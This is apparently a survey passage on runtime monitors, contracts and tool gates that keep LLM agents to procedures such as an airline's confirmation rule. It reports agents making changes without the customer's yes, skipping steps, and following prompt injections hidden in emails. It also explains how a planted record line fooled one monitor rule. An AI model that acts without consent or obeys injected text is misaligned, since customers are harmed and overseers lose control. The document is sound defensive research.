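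The published scores are mostly old. On AgentOrca's 663 tasks, GPT-4o passed 69 percent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49 percent and Llama 3.1 70B 31 percent. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 passed 92 percent of the healthcare tasks, but the researchers did not run it on the others because of the cost. Of the 18 models tested on the current SOPBench, the reasoning model o4-mini-high did best, several other strong models passed 30 to 50 percent, and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did much worse. Users could also easily talk the agents into ignoring the procedure.

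*Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, July 2026) compares ways of presenting SOPBench's procedures to six models. With pseudo-code generated from the machine-readable rules in place of the official English, no model did significantly worse, and the pass rate rose by as much as 16.0 points where the English had worked badly. A low SOPBench score can therefore be partly due to how the prompt presents the procedure. Jin likewise found that the same protocol can produce very different scores when it is worded differently.

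### AgentLTL

Elkoussy and Perez designed AgentLTL to use one specification for scoring old conversations, blocking bad tool calls and training the model. A company that uses a separate program or measure for each job may apply different rules in each.

AgentLTL records each tool call as a tuple containing the tool's name, its arguments, the result and the call's position in the trace. Rules combine temporal logic operators with conditions on these fields. They can also apply to every item of a kind, for example by requiring the agent to eventually write back every file it reads. The developer writes the rules by hand in terms of tool calls, which avoids translating a policy by machine but requires an expert.

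To test models, Elkoussy and Perez built tasks from twelve patterns, such as repeating a step until a condition holds or treating odd and even numbers differently. The tools have names like "tool_a" and perform simple arithmetic, so a model can't know the answer without calling them. Each task needs 2 to 50 calls. For each task, a program generates the correct trace and derives six groups of rules from it. These cover which branch to take, arguments copied from the prompt, the overall order of calls, the order within pairs of calls, the number of calls, and exact arguments, including those computed from earlier results.

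The table shows results for seven open models, each of which completed 360 runs in every setting. The first three columns of figures are for runs without interference, and the last two are for runs with a live checker. The three conformance columns use the weighted score C.

| Model | Overall-order checks passed | Correct answers | Conformance, no live checker | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
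| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 62.2% | 98.9% | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 68.6% | 43.3% | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45.0% | 82.8% | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 29.2% | 50.8% | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.3% | 94.4% | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 11.1% | 32.5% | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11.9% | 55.6% | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |

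DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94.4 percent of the tasks correctly but passed only 15.3 percent of the checks on overall order. A test of final answers alone would have missed these ordering failures. Elkoussy and Perez suspect that models take shortcuts when following the procedure becomes laborious, for example by sending several calls at once instead of waiting for each result. This may be harmless with arithmetic tools, but an airline agent that sent its proposal and the booking change together would be acting without waiting for the user's confirmation.

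Qwen3-Next shows the reverse, with a conformance score of 0.874 but only 43.3 percent correct answers. It passed 94.4 percent of the checks on exact arguments, but a single wrong number early in a chain of calculations can make the final answer wrong. Elkoussy and Perez deliberately gave these checks little weight so that one arithmetic error would not pull down the whole score. About 73 percent of the weight goes to the order and number of calls. This weighting is reasonable for studying procedure but would be a poor choice for an airline, where following the right steps with the wrong date still puts a passenger on the wrong flight.

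AgentLTL can also check what an answer is based on. In a separate experiment, models with access to the files of 16 Python projects had to locate certain functions and classes. The rule required every name, path or number in the answer to appear in the output of some tool. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered correctly in 49.7 percent of runs, but none of those answers satisfied the rule. The models were also given a stricter prompt, to use only what they had retrieved or refuse. More answers then satisfied the rule, but for the two larger models most of the increase came from refusals, which contain no names and so satisfy it trivially.

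Elkoussy and Perez compared this rule with a language model that read each trace and judged whether the evidence supported the answer. The two agreed on 77.6 percent of traces, slightly more than the 75 percent or so expected if each had accepted answers at random at its own rate (20.9 percent for the rule and 6.4 percent for the judge). Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.09. Comparisons of a checker with human or machine labels should report a measure like kappa, because violations are often rare and two raters can then agree on nearly every conversation without ever flagging the same one.

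In live use, the program adds each proposed call to the trace so far and checks the result before the tool runs. In the block-and-warn setting, the program blocks a violating call and sends the model a warning, but lets the call through if the model repeats it with the same arguments. This raised the scores of five of the seven models, with the largest gain for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and slightly lowered the scores of both Qwen models. The soft-block setting ends the run after three violations of the same rule, and for three models it gave the lowest score of any setting. When the program ends a run early, the model also loses points for the steps it couldn't complete.

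Elkoussy and Perez used the score to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 simplified tasks. Half the reward for each attempt was the conformance score, and the rest was divided equally between a correct answer and closeness to the correct trace. After training, correct answers on the full set of test tasks rose from 13.4 to 57.2 percent and conformance from 0.562 to 0.775, while the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. On two patterns excluded from training, correct answers rose from 7.7 to 46.2 percent, so the model seems to have learned something more general than particular sequences of calls. One pattern with nested loops stayed at zero.

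These gains are large, but they come from one small model using artificial tools, and the mixed reward makes it impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the conformance score. Training on a checker's verdicts also makes errors in the specification more harmful. If the airline's formula lacked the "always" that makes a yes lapse, a checker used only for reports would miss some violations that the agent was making anyway. A model trained on the same formula would receive the full conformance score for making a change after the customer had written "wait, what about my bags?", and might well learn not to ask for confirmation again.

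## Checking a conversation while it runs

A monitor checks events as they occur. If an airline agent's scaffold runs the monitor before each tool call, the monitor can detect an unconfirmed change in time to stop it, whereas a recording can only show the change afterward. For some rules, though, whether the agent has complied depends on what happens later in the conversation, so the monitor can't decide yet.

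### The monitoring algorithm

Before any conversation starts, a program compiles the specification into a deterministic finite automaton, a finite-state machine in which every event leads from each state to exactly one next state. Where the booking rule's table had no entry because the protocol forbids the action, the automaton moves to an extra state, "violated", which it can never leave. A conversation has obeyed the rule if it ends in an accepting state. "Chatting" and "confirmed" are accepting states, but "violated" isn't.

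During the conversation, the monitor grounds each event and advances the automaton, as a program does when it replays a recording. After each event, it reports the new state's verdict.

The rule that the airline must make or refuse every requested change has its own automaton, with an accepting state, "nothing outstanding", and a non-accepting state, "request outstanding". The table traces both rules through the second booking conversation.

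| Event | Yes rule | Obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Customer asks to move booking 123 | chatting (currently satisfied) | request outstanding (currently violated) |
| Agent looks up the booking | chatting (currently satisfied) | request outstanding (currently violated) |
| Agent proposes March 7 for $50 | chatting (currently satisfied) | request outstanding (currently violated) |
| Customer writes "just do it" | chatting (currently satisfied) | request outstanding (currently violated) |
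| Agent calls the update tool | violated (permanently violated) | nothing outstanding (currently satisfied) |

The last tool call breaks the yes rule but fulfils the obligation, so the monitor has to give a separate verdict on each rule. If the scaffold waits for the verdicts before it runs the tool, the booking is still on March 5 when the monitor detects the violation.

### Four verdicts

An unfinished conversation needs more than a pass or a fail. Xiao and colleagues use four verdicts from earlier work on runtime verification, the field that checks running programs against specifications:

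- **Permanently satisfied:** every possible continuation obeys the rule.
- **Permanently violated:** every possible continuation breaks the rule.
- **Currently satisfied:** the conversation would obey the rule if it ended now, but some continuation would break it.
- **Currently violated:** the conversation would break the rule if it ended now, but some continuation would obey it.

A program can assign these verdicts to the automaton's states in advance. An accepting state is permanently satisfied if it leads only to accepting states, and currently satisfied if it can also lead to a non-accepting one. A non-accepting state is permanently violated if it leads only to non-accepting states, and currently violated if it can also lead to an accepting one.

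The yes rule is never permanently satisfied, because the agent could always make an unconfirmed change later. The obligation to answer requests is never permanently violated or permanently satisfied, because an outstanding request can still get an answer and a customer can always make another request. The retail shop's rule against looking up an order before identifying the customer is permanently satisfied once the customer identifies herself, so the monitor can then stop checking it.

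When the conversation ends, the current verdicts become final.

### What halting can enforce

The yes rule is a safety property because every trace that breaks it contains an event at which the verdict becomes "permanently violated". The obligation to respond is not a safety property, since the agent may still respond as long as the conversation is unfinished.

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), on which Xiao and colleagues build, shows that a monitor that can only halt a run can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor cannot enforce an obligation to answer a request. If it halts the conversation while the request is outstanding, it causes the violation itself, and if it lets the conversation continue, the agent may still never respond. To guarantee a response, something other than the monitor has to act, such as a scaffold that hands the request to a human.

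A deadline partly helps. If the airline requires the agent to make or refuse a change within its next three actions, the monitor can report a failure at the third action instead of waiting for the conversation to end. But halting at that point still leaves the customer without an answer.

For the yes rule, the scaffold can refuse the one tool call and let the agent ask again without ending the conversation. But if the automaton moves to "violated" when the agent merely attempts the change, it stays there and rejects every later change, even after the customer says yes. To avoid this, *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) separates attempts from completed effects. The audit log keeps the attempt, but the check on the next call considers only completed effects. Restarting the monitor after each refusal is unsafe because it could erase an approval or the withdrawal of one.

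### Monitors for session types

Researchers were checking live conversations between programs long before language models could call tools. In 2012, Ancona, Drossopoulou and Mascardi generated a monitor from a global session type for software agents written in the language Jason. The monitor is itself an agent, and its state is the part of the session type that remains. When an agent sends a message, the monitor checks whether its current state allows that message. If so, it updates the state to what may follow. Otherwise, the message breaks the protocol.

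A monitor can follow a conversation without backtracking only if each message leaves one possible remainder of the type. Suppose a type offers a choice between "lookup, then change" and "lookup, then refuse". Both branches fit after the lookup, so a monitor that commits to the first will wrongly report a violation if the agent refuses. Backtracking to try the other branch avoids this error but is slower. Ancona, Barbieri and Mascardi, in *Global Session Types for Dynamic Checking of Protocol Conformance of Multi-Agent Systems*, call types without such ambiguities deterministic. An ambiguous type can often be rewritten as a deterministic one, here as "lookup, then either change or refuse".

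Ancona and colleagues also added an operator that joins two types end to end, so that types can express rules that depend on counting. In their example, Alice sends any number of "ping" messages and Bob must answer with the same number of "pong" messages. No finite-state machine can check this, because it would need a different state for every possible count. An airline would need to count in the same way to check that its agent sends one receipt for each booking in a batch of any size.

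A single monitor that receives every message is hard to arrange when the participants run on different computers. In *Practical interruptible conversations*, Hu, Neykova and colleagues gave each participant its own monitor. A developer writes the global protocol in Scribble, a language based on multiparty session types, and a tool projects it to a local protocol for each participant. At the start of a conversation, each monitor turns its local protocol into a finite-state machine. Every message a participant sends or receives must pass through its monitor, which protects both that participant and the others from messages that violate the protocol.

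Hu and colleagues built the system into the software of the Ocean Observatories Initiative, which collects data from a network of ocean sensors. One of its protocols lets a user pause a stream of sensor data at any moment. Ordinary session types can't describe this well because they require one participant to make each choice, and the user may interrupt while the sensor's agent is still sending. Some data will also arrive after the pause. The extended system labels each message with the part of the protocol it belongs to, so the receiving program can discard late messages without treating them as violations. The researchers prove that local checks are still enough to enforce the global protocol when participants can interrupt. A customer service protocol would need something similar, because customers also interrupt in chats.

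Monitoring added little time. Ten remote calls took 0.108 seconds without monitors and 0.122 seconds with them, and most of the difference came from building the state machines at the start.

In *On the Monitorability of Session Types, in Theory and Practice*, Bartolo Burlò, Francalanza and Scalas (2021) call a monitor sound if it flags only programs that do not fit the session type, and complete if it can flag all of them. They prove that for two-party session types, no monitor can be both if it observes only a program's messages and not its code. Their own monitors are sound and meet a weaker form of completeness.

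One source of the difficulty is code that never runs. A program might contain an instruction to send a forbidden message in a branch that no conversation reaches. A type checker rejects the program because it checks every branch, but the program always sends the same messages as a correct one, so a monitor can't flag it without also flagging the correct program. An airline can accept this because dead code doesn't affect what its agent does to bookings.

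### ContrAgent

Xiao and colleagues built ContrAgent to apply their assume-guarantee contracts to language-model agents. It tracks each contract's assumption and guarantee as the conversation proceeds. The contract fails if the guarantee is permanently violated and the assumption is not. If the assumption is permanently violated, the contract no longer binds the agent. Otherwise, the contract remains active. When an assumption depends on something the customer has yet to do, blame for a violation stays provisional until the conversation ends.

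ContrAgent keeps a formula for what the rest of the conversation must satisfy and rewrites it after each event, rather than building the automata in full. After a customer's request, for example, the obligation's formula gains the condition ◇(change ∨ refuse), which disappears once the agent makes the change or refuses. The work for each event does not grow with the length of the conversation.

ContrAgent can report a violation late because it does so only when the formula simplifies to "false". Suppose two rules together leave the condition "eventually refund, and never refund". No continuation can satisfy it, so the correct verdict is already "permanently violated", but ContrAgent will continue checking the conversation if its simplifier misses the contradiction. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this possible delay. Every violation ContrAgent does report is a real breach of the contract,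 provided the labels are correct.

ContrAgent was tested live on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures with checkable steps. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 40 tasks in each of seven domains. ContrAgent was compared with giving the agent no procedure, putting the procedure in its prompt, and having a second language model judge each call. "Success" is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks that ended without the forbidden action.

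| Setting | Success | Safety | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | 1.96 s |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s more |
| Second model as guard | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s more |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s more |

The prompt and the second model made the agent safer mainly by blocking too much. On tasks with ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed 18 percent of what the procedure permitted, while the agent under ContrAgent completed all of it. When the agent ran on the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompted agent's safety fell from 94 to 45 percent. Under ContrAgent, safety stayed at 98 percent because its verdicts don't depend on the agent's ability, but success fell from 90 to 68 percent.

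These are strong results, but SOPBench suits ContrAgent. The developers compiled the contracts from the benchmark's structured procedures, so they largely avoided the translation problem that an airline with a 50-page manual would face. They also didn't report a test that combined the contracts with a prompt, although most companies would use both.

The same contracts caught a smaller share of violations in recorded conversations than in the live test. They caught 75.1 percent of the 5,435 recorded traces in which an agent broke a procedure, but only 54.7 percent of the 95 from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used in the live test. Correcting the most influential label raised the overall figure only to 75.4 percent, so wrong labels do not explain the misses. Xiao and colleagues attribute them to violations that no contract covered. The live agent had no procedure in its prompt, so it may have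 made cruder mistakes than the recorded agents, which could explain much of the difference between the two tests. For 19 of 23 models, the contracts raised false alarms on less than 1 percent of safe traces.

The checks are very fast. With 38 to 65 contracts loaded, the median check of a SOPBench call took 0.097 milliseconds on a laptop, and 99 percent took less than 0.3 milliseconds. The paper describes this as "orders of magnitude" faster than guards that use a model. That is true of a single check, but over a whole task ContrAgent added about a tenth as much time as the second model did.

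ContrAgent can also score finished conversations. On *τ²-Bench*, it applied 37 policy rules to 4,464 traces. Claude 3.7 succeeded in all four attempts at 25 to 60 percent of the tasks, depending on the domain, but no task had four successful attempts that were all free of violations. Nearly all of its successful traces broke a ban on writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, 19 to 59 percent of tasks had four successful attempts with no violations, so the zero result mostly reflects one fairly minor kind of violation. The 37 rules are limited to those that a program can check from tool names, arguments and the order of calls, which seems to leave out the airline's yes rule because it depends on what the customer wrote.

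Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, which makes software for enforcing contracts on agents, and ContrAgent's code began as a version of that software. The company therefore has an interest in the results. The code is public, so other researchers can repeat the tests.

### What monitors miss in recorded attacks

Besides customers, attackers can lead an agent to break a rule through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email. The benchmark AgentDojo contains thousands of recorded runs with such attacks. Another benchmark, STAC, has 483 chains of tool calls in which each call looks harmless by itself but the chain ends in a harmful step.

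In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed these recordings through MonPoly, an existing monitor for a temporal logic that can refer to data and elapsed time. They wrote five rules, much like the airline's, that each require approval before one class of risky action: deleting things, disabling protections, paying money, sending data out, or changing settings. They also tried the rules on R-Judge, a collection of safe and unsafe agent records.

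| Recordings | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (GPT-4o) | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | None in the benchmark |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The rules missed most of R-Judge's unsafe records because the harm was in what the agent wrote, such as private information or bad advice, not in the tools it called. In STAC, 136 chains ended in actions outside the five classes, including edits to spam rules and calendars. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4 percent of successful attacks but also 79.2 percent of harmless runs, because both the legitimate tasks and the attacks involve moving money.

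The false alarms come largely from the recordings. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval, because each has only one user message, at the start, and the user never gets to answer a proposal. The rule "no payment without approval" therefore amounts to "no payment", and a list of forbidden words would have worked as well. Kekatos and colleagues looked for approvals in 1,980 recorded *τ-bench* conversations, where the policy requires the user to say yes, and found permission before the change in 52.5 percent. Monitors for rules like the airline's need recordings of that kind, but *τ-bench* doesn't label attacks. None of the three attack collections has real timestamps, so a rule such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old" can't be tested on them.

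Rules that use data from earlier in the conversation did better. One flagged a bank transfer only if the recipient had not appeared in earlier account records. Compared with the general payment rule, it cut false alarms from 44 to 24 percent of harmless banking runs, but detection fell from 79.2 to 70.0 percent. An attacker could defeat this rule by planting one line formatted like an account record, which made 94 percent of the flagged transfers look legitimate. None of the planted lines worked once the rule accepted recipients only from the results of lookups the agent had made, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. An attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup could still defeat the rule.

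Xiao and colleagues also replayed AgentDojo recordings and reported far fewer false alarms. Their contracts reduced the attack success rate from 18.0 to 5.3 percent across 22 models and blocked only 0.8 percent of legitimate activity. But the contracts listed each task's legitimate recipients, taken partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, and a real company would rarely have such a list. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82 percent involved no malicious tool call. Some distracted the agent, and others changed what it told the user.

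Timing matters as well as the detection rate. In 52.4 percent of AgentDojo's successful attacks, the agent broke one of the five general rules before the harmful call, usually one call earlier. In another 17.7 percent, the only warning came at the harmful call itself. That is soon enough if the scaffold waits for the verdict, but too late if a person has to read an alert. Both studies only replayed recordings, so they provide no evidence of what an agent would have tried after a block.

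### Why one kind of monitor is not enough

Some rules concern the order of events and others the content of a message, and a notation that suits one kind is often clumsy for the other. Ferrando gives the example of an agent that repairs computer systems. The agent needs approval and a recent backup before it makes a repair, a rule that is natural to write in temporal logic. Any report it sends outside the company must go to an approved address and contain no passwords, which is easier to check with a few lines of ordinary code.

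His system, AgenticRV, lets both kinds of monitor check the same agent. Each monitor receives only the information it needs, and the system translates its verdict into a common form such as "permit" or "reject". The system blocks the action if any required monitor rejects it. The temporal monitor never receives the text of the report, which is useful when reports contain secrets.

Ferrando tested this with seven scripted sequences containing 34 tool calls, six of them unsafe. Without monitors, all six ran. The temporal monitor alone let two through: a report to an unapproved address and a secret report labelled as harmless. The content monitor alone also let two through, both repairs with missing or outdated approval. Together they blocked all six unsafe calls and none of the 28 safe ones. The scripts were designed to need both monitors, so the result shows that the combination works but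 doesn't measure how often real agents would need it.

Developers need to choose each monitor's input carefully. In the experiment, an approval expired after six steps, and the monitor counted only the events it received. If a developer removed routine lookups from the input to save time, the monitor would undercount the steps and might permit a repair after the approval had expired.

### Several agents and no agreed log

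AgenticRV assumes that one central program receives every event in order. Suppose instead that the airline splits the work between a chat agent, which talks to the customer, and a booking agent, which makes the changes. The customer says yes, and the chat agent passes this on to the booking agent. Then the customer writes "wait, what about my bags?" The chat agent forwards that too, but the booking agent makes the change before the second message arrives.

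In a log sorted by time, the customer's objection comes before the change, so the change breaks the rule, but in the booking agent's own log the change comes first and is allowed. Sorting by time also relies on the agents' clocks agreeing. Everyone can establish the order of events only from each agent's sequence of steps and the messages between agents, since an agent must send a message before another can receive it. When no chain of steps and messages connects two events, neither has to come first.

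Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, deals with this by judging a rule from the position of the agent that has to act. An event belongs to that agent's causal past if such a chain leads from the event to the agent's current step. The logic adds an operator, @B(φ), which means that φ holds at agent B's latest event in the causal past. It combines this with operators about earlier events, including "since", written S. The booking agent's condition for making a change could be

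@Chat(¬other S yes),

which means that, at the latest step of the chat agent that the booking agent has any information about, the customer had said yes and had sent no other message since.

To evaluate such conditions, each agent keeps a vector clock, a list of how many events from each agent are in its causal past. It also stores whether each part of the condition was true at the latest of those events from each agent. It attaches both to every message it sends. The receiver compares the counts and copies the entries where the sender's information is newer, so a delayed message can't overwrite more recent information. Bollig proves that the value each agent computes always matches the formal definition, and checks the core of the proof with the proof assistant Lean.

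The proof doesn't guarantee that an agent's information is up to date. In the airline's case, the condition is true when the booking agent acts because the customer's objection hasn't reached it yet. In Bollig's main example, an agent likewise merges a code change after a message that the tests passed, while a message about a later failure is still in transit. A monitor with a complete log would have blocked the merge, but no program limited to the merging agent's information could have detected the failure. If the airline can't accept this, it has to make the chat agent hold back new customer messages until the change is complete, or treat an objection that arrives during the change as too late.

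The logic does catch errors that careless message handling would let through. The merging agent also checks that the version it is about to merge is the one that was tested, so a pass for an old version doesn't count. For this check, it uses a term for the value of a variable at the latest event it knows of from another agent.

For the code-review condition, the monitor took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. The extra data grows with the number of agents. In a separate test with a fixed condition, it rose from 1.1 kilobytes per message with 2 agents to 17.0 kilobytes with 32.

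Writing the conditions correctly may be harder than running them. In three separate runs, Bollig asked a coding agent based on GPT-6 Astra to write a condition about another agent's history. All three final versions worked, but in one run the coding agent first put "since" outside the @ operator, so the condition referred to the wrong agent's history. It found the mistake only when it ran its own tests.

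## Restricting the actions a model can take

A scaffold can stop a forbidden tool call by leaving the tool off the list it sends to the model, or by checking each call the model writes and discarding forbidden ones before they run. Sikaroudi's Python library Concordat mainly leaves forbidden tools off the list. Agent-C, by Kamath and colleagues, checks calls with a constraint solver and makes the model write a different call in place of a forbidden one.

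Both systems put a gate between the model and its tools, which is code that controls which calls run. An unconfirmed change can then take effect only if the gate wrongly classifies another reply as a yes or the change bypasses the gate, whereas a prompt can only make such a change less likely.

### Withholding tools

With Concordat, a developer writes the agent as a Python class whose methods are its tools. The developer marks each method with the state in which the model may use it and the state it leads to, and the library builds the state machine from these marks. A developer can also reserve steps for people. In Sikaroudi's refund agent, the model may propose a refund once it has verified the customer's identity, but a person has to approve the refund.

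Before each model turn, the scaffold looks up the actions permitted in the current state and sends the model only those tools. For the airline, the model gets the lookup tools in the "chatting" state and gets the update tool only in "confirmed". If the model still writes a call to a missing tool, perhaps because the name appeared earlier in the conversation, the scaffold returns an error without running anything. Concordat also turns off parallel tool calls, where a model sends several calls in one reply, because each call has to be checked against the state that the previous one left.

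A tool list that keeps changing can confuse a model. In the first live run, the model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer on the list. Sikaroudi then added a note to the prompt explaining that tools appear step by step, and ended each tool result with a line listing the actions now allowed.

### An airline with impatient customers

Sikaroudi tested Concordat on the 50 airline tasks of *τ-bench*. The standard agent was the benchmark's own, which had the policy in its prompt and could use every tool at every turn. The Concordat agent was the same agent with its actions restricted by the two-state machine for the yes rule. Sikaroudi also instructed the simulated customers to push back, without using the word "yes", the first time the agent asked them to confirm a change, and to agree only if it asked again about the same change. An agent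 that follows the rule can therefore still complete every task by asking twice.

Claude Haiku 5.5 was the agent in three runs, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the customer. In a fourth run, gpt-4.1 was both agent and customer. The table counts only the task-runs that both agents completed, because an API quota cut some of Haiku's task-runs short.

| Model | Agent | Tasks passed | Unconfirmed changes | Task-runs with an unconfirmed change |
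|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 112 of 128 | 50 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 20 of 50 | 26 | 13 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 | 0 |

If both agents were equally likely to break the rule, the chance of a difference at least this large would be 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for Haiku and 1 × 10⁻⁴ for gpt-4.1 (Fisher's exact test). The Haiku figure overstates the certainty because it treats the 128 task-runs as independent, although they repeat the same 50 tasks. Both figures matter less than they seem to because the gate and the metric use the same keyword check for a yes, which guaranteed that Concordat would have zero violations. The main findings are how often the standard agent broke the rule and how the gate affected task success.

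The standard agent broke the rule in about a quarter of cases with either model, but never with cooperative customers. Over all 50 tasks with those customers, Haiku made every change directly after an explicit yes, and both agents passed 44. A partial run of 20 tasks with Claude Opus 5.5 also had no unconfirmed changes, though under a looser test for a yes. The benchmark's usual customers would therefore not have exposed the problem. The one-quarter figure is also a poor guide to the rate at a real airline, which would depend on how many customers push back and how.

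Sikaroudi compared task success using McNemar's test, which counts only the task-runs that one agent passed and the other failed. With Haiku, the standard agent alone passed 13 task-runs and the Concordat agent alone passed 6 (p = 0.17). With gpt-4.1, the numbers were 7 and 9 (p = 0.80). Neither difference is significant, but this is weak evidence that the gate doesn't reduce task success. For Haiku, a rough 95 percent interval for the gate's effect on the success rate extends from a gain of 1 percentage point to a loss of 12.

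The comparison is also unfair to Concordat, because *τ-bench* rewards the right final database even when the agent broke the confirmation rule. In the first Haiku run, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still earned the full reward. In 11 of the 13 task-runs that only the standard agent passed, it made the change without confirmation, while the Concordat agent gave up and transferred the customer to a human. If those 11 counted as failures, the standard agent would have passed at most 101 task-runs, against Concordat's 105.

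Other violations did damage. In one gpt-4.1 task, a customer wanted to downgrade a family's flights and answered the request for confirmation with "just do it". The standard agent created a new booking that nobody had asked for, later modified the original one, and failed the task. The Concordat agent said it needed a clear yes, restated the change, and made only the correct change after the customer said yes.

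After the Haiku runs, Sikaroudi added three sentences to the Concordat agent's prompt, telling it to ask again when a customer pushes back, and not to treat the pushback as a yes or a reason to transfer the customer. The gpt-4.1 runs came after this edit, so both the model and the prompt had changed, and the better result can't be credited to either one alone. Only the Concordat agent received these instructions. The standard agent might also have broken the rule less often with them, and testing both agents with the same instructions would show how much of the difference comes from the gate.

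In the first Haiku run under pressure, the Concordat agent tried only once to change a booking before the user said yes. Withholding a tool therefore seems to prevent most attempts, and rejecting calls serves as a backup. Withholding tools also saved a little money with Haiku ($1.64 against $1.76 for that run), probably because the scaffold sent fewer tool descriptions. With gpt-4.1, the Concordat agent cost more ($3.47 against $3.13) because its conversations were longer.

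### Telling the model and stopping it

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) ran something close to that missing experiment in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, though with a different kind of task. A user gives the agent a project with many steps, such as a procurement plan, then asks for steps out of order, cancels some and mentions finished ones again. The agent must do each permitted step exactly once. The researchers kept the rules and the model the same and varied how the agent received the state of the project.

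| What the agent received | Episodes without an error (Qwen3-235B, no reasoning before replies) |
|---|---|
| The conversation so far | 38% |
| An accurate checklist every turn | 55% |
| A direct instruction every turn, such as "already done" | 84% |
| The instruction, plus a gate that refuses forbidden steps | 98% |

An accurate on-screen record helped much less than one might expect. In one episode, the agent repeated a step that the checklist showed as done. When the model reasoned before each reply, the gaps between settings shrank, and the last two no longer differed significantly.

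The 98 percent is mostly due to the gate. A trivial program with no memory, which attempted every step the user mentioned, scored 99 percent behind the same gate. Zhang and colleagues also built a gate from the airline policy in *τ²-Bench*. It raised the success rate of the 235-billion-parameter model from 39 to 54 percent but did not help a 35-billion-parameter model that already rarely broke the policy. A gate made the smaller model do worse on PM-Bench than it did with only the transcript. In that benchmark the agent has to recognise from free text that a task is due, and the gate enforced a model's mistaken judgements. A gate is a good choice for rules whose state a program can establish reliably. The yes rule meets that condition if the yes comes from a button, but less clearly if it comes from a chat message.

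### Making the model generate again

Concordat's state machine for the airline controls which tools are available but not the arguments the model passes to them, so once the customer has said yes, the model can change any booking to any date. Agent-C's rules compare a call's arguments with earlier calls and with the company's records, so the system can check a call only after the model has written it.

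With an open-weight model, which developers can download and run themselves, the scaffold can see the probability of every possible next token and can delete what the model has just written. Kamath and colleagues use this as follows:

1. The model writes the name of a tool. If it writes ordinary text instead, the procedure for tool calls stops there.
2. The model writes the arguments one at a time. If one has the wrong type, such as text in place of a number, the system deletes that argument and the model writes it again.
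3. Once all the required arguments are present, the system fetches any records that the rules mention, such as the owner of an order. It adds the call to the trace and asks the solver whether the trace can still continue in a way that satisfies the rules.
4. If it can, the scaffold runs the call. Otherwise, the system deletes the call back to the tool's name, and the model tries again with a penalty on repeating the same text.

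A solver can also time out. Agent-C runs a call only if the solver finds a permitted continuation, so a timeout blocks the call.

Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal the probabilities of all tokens, so the system can't rewind these models. Instead, it waits for a complete reply, extracts the tool call, and applies the same checks. If the call fails the checks, the system discards it and sends the whole prompt again. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B, an open model, and conformance was 100 percent with both. On the airline tasks, switching from rewinding to resending raised the average output per model call from 415 to 899 tokens, and the share of tasks completed fell from 39.3 to 36.7 percent. On the retail tasks, the share completed fell from 42.1 to 36.5 percent.

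The published procedure for closed models reuses the same prompt for each attempt, so the model isn't told what was wrong with the last one. The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5 at temperature 0, where a model chooses its most likely text. Many of its retries may therefore have repeated the same forbidden call.

After a fixed number of failed attempts to produce a permitted call, Agent-C substitutes a call to a tool named "emit_error". This tool changes no records and only adds a message to the conversation with possible reasons for the failure. The model reads this message on its next step and can then ask the customer for missing details, hand over to a human, or keep trying the same thing. If it never finds a permitted call, it produces errors but doesn't violate the protocol.

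Rules that require a later action are harder to enforce. If the model tries to end the conversation before closing an open file, Agent-C can't close the file for it, and the run ends in an error state. The researchers' proof of conformance covers only runs that end normally. Schneider established this limit for monitors that can only halt a run.

### Agent-C against other guardrails

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on *τ-bench*'s 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. They also added 17 adversarial tasks to each domain, in which the customer wants something forbidden, such as cancelling a stranger's reservation. "Utility" is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed without breaking a rule. Agent-C achieved 100 percent conformance with every model on every set of tasks.

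| Model and domain | Conformance without a guardrail, ordinary tasks | Conformance without a guardrail, adversarial tasks | Utility without a guardrail | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 23.5% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 47.1% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 70.6% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 78.4% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

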